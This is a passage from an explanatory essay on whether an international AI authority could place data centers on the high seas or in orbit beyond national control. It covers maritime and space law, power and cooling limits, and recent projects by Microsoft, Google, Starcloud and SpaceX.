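Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state has sovereignty up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. It also controls economic installations, such as oil platforms and presumably data centers, up to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometers) from its coast. Beyond that are the high seas, which no state can claim and where all states are free to build. The United States hasn't ratified the convention but accepts most of its rules.

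A floating data center on the high seas would still be subject to national law. A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it flies, and that state normally has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is less clear about fixed platforms, though a state that registers or operates one would probably claim jurisdiction. The convention also leaves open the possibility of ships sailing under the flag of the United Nations, its specialized agencies or the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI authority isn't on that list, but might qualify if it became a UN specialized agency.

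Otherwise the authority would need a flag state, and other governments could put pressure on that state. In 2019 Panama, which has one of the world's largest ship registries, withdrew its flag from about 60 ships linked to Iran and Syria after the United States had restored sanctions on Iran. A ship without a flag is in a worse position, because any country's warships may board it.

States haven't always respected such sites either. In 1968 an Italian engineer declared independence on a platform he had built in the Adriatic, just outside what were then Italy's territorial waters. Italian police occupied it within two months, and the navy later blew it up. Britain was more tolerant of Sealand, an old wartime platform off its coast, where a company called HavenCo opened a data center in 2000. The company sought customers who wanted to avoid national laws, but it found few and closed within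 a decade.

A data center can work well in the sea. In 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed container with 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, and left it there for two years. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. However, their electricity came from Orkney through a cable, and a large site more than 370 kilometers from shore would need its own supply. Russia's floating nuclear plant, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, produces about 70 megawatts, so a data center the size of New Carlisle would need 18 such plants. Alternatively, a large gas tanker could visit about every two weeks, but some port would have to be willing to fill it, and any navy could stop the data center by turning the tanker back.

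### In orbit

A data center in orbit would avoid most of these problems with power. In the right orbit, its solar panels would be in sunlight nearly all the time. No single country could cut its data connection, because it could send data to any country that allowed a ground station. By a rough calculation, 2.5 square kilometers of panels could power as many chips as New Carlisle has, which is a small fraction of the area that panels on the ground would need.

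Getting rid of heat is harder. Space has no air or water to carry it away, so a satellite has to radiate it from large panels. Each square meter of panel at room temperature radiates roughly 0.8 kilowatts from its two sides combined, so matching New Carlisle would take about 1.2 square kilometers of panels.

So far companies have built only small experiments. On October 1, 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite for its Project Suncatcher. It carries four of Google's AI chips, which can run a small model for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). Google plans to experiment with it for a year, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (2026). The startup Starcloud raised $250 million in August to build orbital data centers (Deutscher,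 2026, *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*).

SpaceX's plans are much larger. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio frequencies, authorized it to launch up to a million satellites for a data-center network called Starmind. Each would be 70 to 75 meters long and orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometers up (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX must have the first in orbit by November 2033 and all of them by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). These are deadlines, so SpaceX could start much sooner.

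Szondy describes the project as a way to avoid the physical and regulatory limits of ground-based data centers. But SpaceX still needed a government's permission, and the FCC attached conditions and postponed its decision on part of the application, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026).

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes some state involvement unavoidable. No country may claim any part of space, but each must authorize and supervise what its companies do there. The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. An international organization can keep its own register, as the European Space Agency does, if it accepts a 1975 convention on registration and most of its members have ratified both treaties. It is less clear that keeping a register would give the authority the same jurisdiction as a state. Its members would also share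 responsibility for its compliance with the Outer Space Treaty, so they would have a legal reason to monitor it.

The authority would also need a member state to register its radio frequencies, because governments file these with the International Telecommunication Union. It would need a rocket and a launch site too. Even Google, one of the world's richest companies, launched its satellite on a SpaceX Falcon 9 from an American military base, Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, as Rojas reports in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (2026). China, Russia, India, Japan and Europe can also launch satellites, but not yet in the numbers that a large data center would require.

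Chips would be harder to replace in orbit than on land. If they failed at the 9 percent annual rate seen in Meta's training of Llama 3, and nobody could repair them, only 62 percent would still work after five years. Radiation might raise the failure rate. The authority could maintain its computing power only by launching new satellites with new chips, so the chipmaking countries would keep their leverage and the countries that launch the satellites would gain some. The satellites would also be easy targets for the few states that can shoot them down.

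These limits would matter less if the authority could also manufacture in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country with a temporary lead might make it permanent by taking control of the rest. The ban on claiming territory in space might not stop a country that powerful. But a chip factory in orbit would need the same kinds of machines and materials as one on Earth, and the authority would have to launch them or learn to make them there.
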